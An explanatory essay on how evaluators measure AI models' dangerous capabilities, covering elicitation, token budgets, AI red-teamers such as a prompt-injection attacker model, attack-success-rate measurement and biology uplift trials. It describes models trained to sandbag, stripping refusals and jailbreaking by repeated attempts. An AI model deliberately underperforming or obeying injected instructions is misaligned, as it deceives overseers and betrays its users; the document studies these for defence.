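An evaluator can get less out of a model than such a person would in five main ways: leaving its refusals in place, prompting it poorly, giving it poor tools, stopping it too early, or not training it further.

OpenAI measured the effect of refusals when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the released version scored zero on long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing, gave it more biology data and practice with a web browser, and found that it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about what the model knew. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never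 refused OpenAI's test tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

Evaluators often change prompts and tools together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting one type of flaw even more, from 5% to 71%, and Barnett and Thiergart add that the figure reached 100% when the model could make several attempts. The user's knowledge also matters. On the simulated networks in OpenAI's study, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. An experienced hacker could supply such hints, but a novice could not.

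Several small shortcomings can add up to a large one. *Frontier Lag* calculates that if an evaluator gets nine settings slightly wrong, and each mistake reduces the model's performance by 5%, 63% of the performance remains (0.95^9). If each mistake reduces it by 10%, only 39% remains. The calculation assumes the losses are independent, but in practice they interact, and a model with plenty of time can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

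### Stopping the model too early

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task, often by capping the tokens (short chunks of text) it reads and writes. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular raised these limits on some of their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI says a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

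With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators run many tasks many times, so they save a lot of money by stopping early, but the cost would be negligible for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A limit of 2 million tokens therefore doesn't represent even an attacker with little money.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set a lower limit would have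 concluded that none of them could.

More tokens help much less with some kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models unusually large token budgets on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table compares these budgets with the largest that evaluators typically use.

| Test | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
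|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the two software tests may be small only because evaluators already use large budgets for them. That would not explain the HealthBench result, where the models barely improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The gains in mathematics and on expert questions varied widely between models.

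McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer. This multiplied the share of tasks solved by 1.11 to 1.71, depending on the test. On the expert questions, extra submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9 points may overstate what an attacker would gain, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, and an attacker without an answer key would have to work out which one that was.

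Hackers can often see whether an exploit works, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed, and may never find out why. Evaluators can therefore reasonably tell a model when it has succeeded at a cyber task, but doing the same in a biology evaluation may overstate the danger.

### Training the model further

An attacker can also improve a model before using it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could raise an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% without outside help. This took the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Renting that much computing power costs tens of dollars.

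Further training can also bring out abilities that a model withholds. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied eleven models that researchers had trained to underperform. Their technique changes a model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. It recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as further training does, and needed only two to five pairs of examples. But the right adjustment depended on how the researchers had taught the model to underperform, which an evaluator would not know if a model had started to hide its abilities by itself.

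OpenAI ran a much more expensive test of further training in its study of gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a strong training system and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI played this attacker itself, with the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models.

The extra training substantially improved gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model using a browser and no longer refusing requests. The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Other methods, such as having the model propose several next steps and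 choose the best, added at most four percentage points. The model tended to fail for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and practice at hacking did little to correct this.

Tens of dollars' worth of computing helped a lot in one study and a huge budget helped little in the other, but the studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI suggests that its gains in cybersecurity were small because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. If so, attackers have more to gain from improving a model whose developer trained it less thoroughly.

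OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its o3 model, because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. It also did worse on all the hacking tests that either model could do without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either area, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights.

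This is unusually good evidence about what an attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence about later attackers, who can use newer methods on the same weights. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have fallen short of what was possible even then, because their training data was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

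For a model with public weights, evaluators should try to match the best elicitation that anyone is willing to share, even if they are worried only about novices. OpenAI points out that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so its result should overstate what a novice could do. But novices don't have to do this work themselves, because people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models that anyone can download.

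Many developers say little about how they elicit their models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight of them had reported by 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as giving models tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI also said it had used versions of GPT-5 that rarely refuse, but not in which evaluations. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, though these companies may have done the work without describing it. Attackers can retrain the compared models from Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai because their weights are public, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers tried retraining them first.

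### When an older model stands in for a newer one

How much we can infer about a model from a proxy depends on which of the two is stronger. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 was useful because o3 was generally stronger. If o3 could not give novices enough help to reach the "High" threshold, gpt-oss probably couldn't either.

An older model's success at a task is also good, though not conclusive, evidence that a more capable successor would succeed. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. It is riskier to infer from an older model's failure that a newer model would also fail, and a developer would have to rely on that inference to call an untested new model safe.

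Readers make the same inference when they cite an old study as evidence about what "AI" can do. *Frontier Lag* used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. The gap was only 3.5 points in papers that gave their test dates, so errors in estimating the missing dates may explain part of the larger figure. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The audit did not repeat the studies with better models, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions would change.

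A developer can reduce the risk by running inexpensive tests on both models to check that they are similar. The EU's code of practice allows something like this. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent outside evaluations if it shows, partly through benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But two models may get similar scores on small budgets and very different ones on large budgets. As budgets grew in the FrontierMath tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Developers should therefore compare the models at large budgets too.

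If progress is steady, a developer can try to correct for a result's age. AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows 2.4-fold in six months and almost 6-fold in a year. But this estimate also depends on the token limit. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If growth were 60% faster than AISI's estimate, task length would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year.

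Sudden jumps are harder to allow for. Two models from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the earlier trend suggested, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. They also completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking challenges, so those tests could not measure how much more they could do.

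Gradual progress can also produce a jump in the success rate when an attack has many steps. A model that completes each of ten independent steps 60% of the time will finish the whole attack in 0.6% of attempts. A successor that completes each step 90% of the time will finish in 35% of attempts. An evaluator who tested only the whole attack would see the older model fail almost every time and get little warning about the newer one, whereas testing the steps separately would give more warning.

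Some developers look for easier "precursor" abilities as warning signs, expecting them to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so soon that it arrives before the next scheduled evaluation, or both may appear together because the same improvement produced them. A better scaffold could produce both at once without a new model.

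An older model's failure is most informative about a newer model when the two are nearly the same. OpenAI relied on this similarity when it tested a near-final version of gpt-oss instead of the released one. A failure by a model from a year earlier would be much weaker evidence.

### When an AI model plays the attacker

Developers also use AI models as red-teamers, because a model can try far more attacks than people can for the same money. An attacking model that is too weak can make the target look safer than it is.

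Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models and used these models to try to get others to comply with 50 harmful requests. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each request. The researchers measured the models' general ability by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

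More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues summarized the typical relationship in a formula. If a is the attacker's exam score, t is the target's and p is the attack's chance of success, then

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = 1.73 × (ln[a ÷ (1 − a)] − ln[t ÷ (1 − t)]) − 0.79

The formula gives an attacker a 31% chance of success against a target with the same exam score. The chance falls to 8% if the attacker scored 60% on the exam and the target 80%, and rises to 71% if those scores are reversed. A developer that red-teams its new model with a smaller one to save money could therefore get a very reassuring result that would not hold against an attacker with a better model.

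The formula is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of their safety training. The exam is also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on its social science questions than on its science and engineering questions, perhaps because persuading a model somewhat resembles persuading a person. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that special training might make a weak model a much stronger attacker than predicted from its exam score.

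The paper predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. Human attackers can use AI models too, so they may remain dangerous, and a red team working without AI will become a worse proxy for them.

### GPT-Red and the human red-teamers

In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had trained specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and had it attack a varied group of models while those models learned to resist. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for a similar stage in training its main models.

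OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers had attacked AI agents. With GPT-5.1 as the target, ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did significantly better when it could practice on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. An evaluator who used GPT-5.5 without practice could have concluded that AI attackers were about as dangerous as human ones, even though the same model was more dangerous with practice.

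The special training mattered most against difficult targets. In another comparison, which OpenAI repeated three times, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make an agent leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. If a model without special attack training fails against a well-protected target, a model with that training might still succeed.

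According to the paper, humans may still find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found. GPT-Red has also had less training in persuading models to give forbidden information, the more relevant skill for someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it. In the competition scenarios, less than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. The rate may be this low partly because GPT-5.6 had practised against the same attacker, much as the Marines improved by fighting the same OPFOR over the same ground. OpenAI tried to allow for this by keeping some types of task, and GPT-Red's strongest attacks, out of the training and testing GPT-5.6 on them separately. Between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks in these tests succeeded. The tests were deliberately harder, but they suggest that 4% would be a poor estimate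 of how often a new attacker would succeed.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition when OpenAI reran them. Those attacks were old by then, and nobody had adapted them to the new model, so an attacker who could study the model might still succeed.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Comparisons between attackers also depend on how researchers count successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an "attack success rate" is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. An attacker can therefore raise the rate by making more attempts at each goal.

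One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one. But the researchers gave the new method 392 attempts at each request and counted the best result, while the established method got one attempt. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of working, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but the difference in success rates isn't enough to establish that.

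Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent ordinary harmful requests 50 times each, without any special technique, to an old Llama 2 model that an earlier study had found relatively safe. At least one attempt worked for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best of 17 special techniques in the earlier study. The two studies judged success slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate, but some attackers' apparent skill may be mostly persistence.

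An evaluator should therefore allow a proxy about as many attempts as the real attacker would get. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. An attacker with 25 attempts, the maximum in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the attacker's account after five attempts, the chance is 23%. For a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, 25 attempts may be far too few.

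Errors in judging the answers can also distort a comparison. Researchers often use an AI model as the judge, and it may wrongly count harmless answers as successes or miss harmful ones. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes that the judge recognizes) × α + (share of failures that it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each break 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The measured success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, so the second looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

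The problem can be worse when successes are rare, as developers hope they are for requests about weapons. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 5.9%, and most of the apparent successes will be false alarms. Having experts check every apparent success would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the successes the judge missed.

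The harmful requests may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a well-known study had used as examples of political activity forbidden by OpenAI. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on requests like these doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates are comparable only if they refer to the same thing and both measure it accurately. A report that GPT-Red succeeds more often than people, or that one company's model is harder to attack than another's, is therefore useful only if it specifies the number of attempts, the requests, the judge and what the attackers could see.

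### Evaluators who are stronger than attackers

Evaluators who take all this advice may overestimate attackers. A red team with unreleased models, stripped of safeguards, and a budget few criminals could match may succeed where an ordinary attacker would fail.

GPT-Red had several such advantages. It could practice on the target, and in training it sometimes saw the target's full record of work and the probabilities behind its choice of words. The competition scenarios also left out protections that OpenAI puts around the model in its real products. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve.

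Even an attacker who can afford many attempts may not be able to make them all. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed when searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but probably not when trying to break into a company's live network, where repeated failures might alert security staff.

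Evaluators can report results for a range of budgets instead of choosing a single attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, and those at high budgets about well-funded ones. The same approach would work for an attacker's other advantages. A developer could report how often its red team succeeds with an ordinary account, with the best open model as an assistant, and with the company's own unreleased models. If only the last produced a workable attack, the developer would know that the danger was real but that a lone terrorist probably could not carry out the attack yet.

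AISI expects more people to have access to large token budgets as prices fall. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model, since attackers can use it too. A test that exaggerates what attackers can do today may therefore be about right for attackers a year or two later.

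## What have trials with human volunteers shown in biology?

Researchers have asked volunteers to plan biological attacks on paper, answer technical questions and do laboratory work, in each case with and without an AI model. The models have often improved what people write. Their effect on laboratory work looks much smaller, although the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

RAND and OpenAI each published a controlled trial in early 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the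 time). OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

RAND's teams used public models, which refused some of their requests, while OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. RAND's result is therefore more relevant to attackers who can't get around refusals. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old.

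### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the 153-person laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants as mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

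Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who checked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three core tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Two further tasks tested basic measurement skills.

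| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row was the trial's main result, and it rests on the nine people who succeeded, five without AI and four with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have reversed it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The interval excludes a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect, but only for people and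 models like those in the trial.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that AI helped at all.

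The AI group also got further through the work. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier on average. Someone who has reached a late step is presumably closer to finishing than someone who never started, so counting only finished tasks probably understates the benefit.

Success was concentrated in a few novices who were evidently much more capable than the rest. Without AI, 18% of participants assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks.

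### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing laboratory work. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, published evidence for the second view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and a colleague had examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials for assembling DNA. Only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right pieces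 and a method that could have worked.

The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case 41% overestimates how often the others would have succeeded at that stage.

Suppose a better model had steered all 60 people who requested any materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have assembled the DNA, twice the actual number. But only 14 people produced the virus, so at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks. The main result could not have risen above 18% unless the model had also helped more people produce the virus.

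Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Their better handling of such questions may matter a great deal for novices, who often don't know how to describe their problem. The trial's results probably understate what the same people could do with current models, but only another trial could show by how much.

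Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half the novices without AI kept their cells alive, which the organizers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But more than four fifths of each group failed at the task of producing a harmless virus, even though they had all the equipment and materials.

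Many participants also made limited use of the AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots beforehand, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though pictures might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video of a technique is easier to follow than a description. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have changed the result.

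### Which design features change the uplift?

A real attacker would work under different conditions. Some of the differences affect both groups' chances of success, and others affect only one group's.

Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of equipping a laboratory, and AI doesn't improve that chance. The attacker's chance of success is then a tenth of the trial's estimate, both with and without AI. The difference between the two chances, in percentage points, also falls to a tenth, but their ratio stays the same. A factor that affects only the AI group changes the ratio too.

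The judgments in this table are mine, and several are debatable.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on measured success | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory, free materials | Too high in both groups | Too low if AI would help obtain them |
| Separate and partly simplified tasks | Too high in both groups | Unclear |
| 156 hours, no study at home | Too low in both groups | Unclear |
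| No help from other people | Too low in both groups | Probably too high |
| Inexperienced AI users | Too low with AI | Too low |
| No filters on dangerous questions | Too high with AI | Too high for attackers with ordinary accounts |
| Comparison group has no AI at all | Too low without AI | Too high as a measure of what one new model adds |

The effect of the time limit is the hardest to judge. More time might have let the AI group turn its lead in the early steps into finished tasks, which would have increased the uplift. But if AI mainly saves time, people without it would eventually catch up. A six-day lead in growing cells, which is a large advantage in an eight-week trial, would matter little to somebody with two years.

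Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them, send email or ask anyone for advice. Help from other people is probably a substitute for AI, so an attacker whose friend is a microbiologist would need a chatbot less. However, the friend might also make the chatbot more useful by noticing when it is wrong.

The organizers supplied everything, which removed the most obvious way AI could help in the laboratory. The trial therefore could not measure how much a chatbot might help someone find a supplier or improvise equipment. It also divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project.

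One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effects on biology. Repeating the trial with some of these features changed would help. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward. The time a trial takes is a bigger problem, since four new frontier models came out while the novices were still working. The researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model.

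### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions for completing all three core tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. I added the ratios.

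| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, though there were only 17 virologists, so the comparison is rough. They may have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner. Evaluators who ask experts whether a novice could carry out a set of instructions should allow for this possible bias.

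The virologists estimated uplift more accurately. Dividing one of their medians by the other gives a ratio of 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the three core tasks from their combined data. This calculation is crude, but it shows that someone can be badly wrong about how often novices succeed and still have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps them.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

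They were then asked to imagine that a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They thus expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because a large outbreak depends on more than a novice's laboratory skill.

Forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures followed wrong choices that better models might have prevented.

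### Better answers on a screen

Novices did far better with AI when the whole test took place on a computer. SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also tried four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

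The novices had access to several of the same models as Active Site's participants, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference between generations of models can't explain why the effect was so much larger. But the participants did differ. Ten had no background in science or engineering and answered the written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 had such a background, could program, and worked on longer computing problems.

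The scores are less alarming than the multiple suggests. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Some tests required people to pick out every correct statement in a list, and a low score on these can hide partial knowledge. The comparison with experts is also imperfect, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

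The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Where this happened, a novice who copied the model's answer would have done better than one who tried to improve it. Copying takes no skill, so the novices' scores are a poor upper bound on what an attacker could learn from the same models. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

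In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's instructions. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Active Site's novices could consult o3 throughout the trial, but most still failed. One reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, and may not recognize a wrong answer.

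Newer models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, showed AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided, though another choice might sometimes have been just as good. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. A trained biologist could supply such a hint more easily than a novice.

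Working scientists report a similar gap. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. But an attacker following a published method needs less judgment than a researcher looking for something new, so these results may understate how much AI could help with a known weapon.

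### Plans by novices and by biologists

Written plans can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory trial could include, such as buying materials and avoiding the police. Gupta and colleagues describe Amazon's trial of a model it had not yet released, in which 527 nonexperts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, 139 of them biological. Amazon gave each participant a one-page profile of an invented attacker, who in the biological scenario was a lone extremist with $7,500.

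Some participants used the model from the start. Others planned with only the internet, and about half of them came back on a second day to improve their plans with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. They found "material uplift" for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological danger, and a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift.

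Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. This demanding standard guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If each of the two comparisons had an independent 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A developer that considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm should prefer a looser rule.

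Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores depend on the specialists' judgment. They had relevant doctorates or long practical experience, but so did the virologists who expected 40% of Active Site's novices to succeed.

Anthropic's early trials were much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined. Zhang and colleagues say that the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

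Anthropic has since tested biologists with PhDs. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, they wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus and scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with only the internet. In a later trial with Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it.

None of the biologists with Mythos Preview produced a complete set of instructions. They made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its users made more critical failures, so small trials may not rank models reliably.

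As with an attack that has many steps, the chance of getting everything right can rise quickly as the average number of failures falls. If failures occurred independently, the chance of making none would be e^(−m), where m is the average number. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 would raise that chance tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%, and at an average of one failure it would be 37%. Real failures are not independent, and a skilled biologist might correct some of them in the laboratory.

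In a second trial with Mythos Preview, about a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5, to be below its threshold for new biological weapons, though less clearly than earlier models. Anthropic also concluded that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

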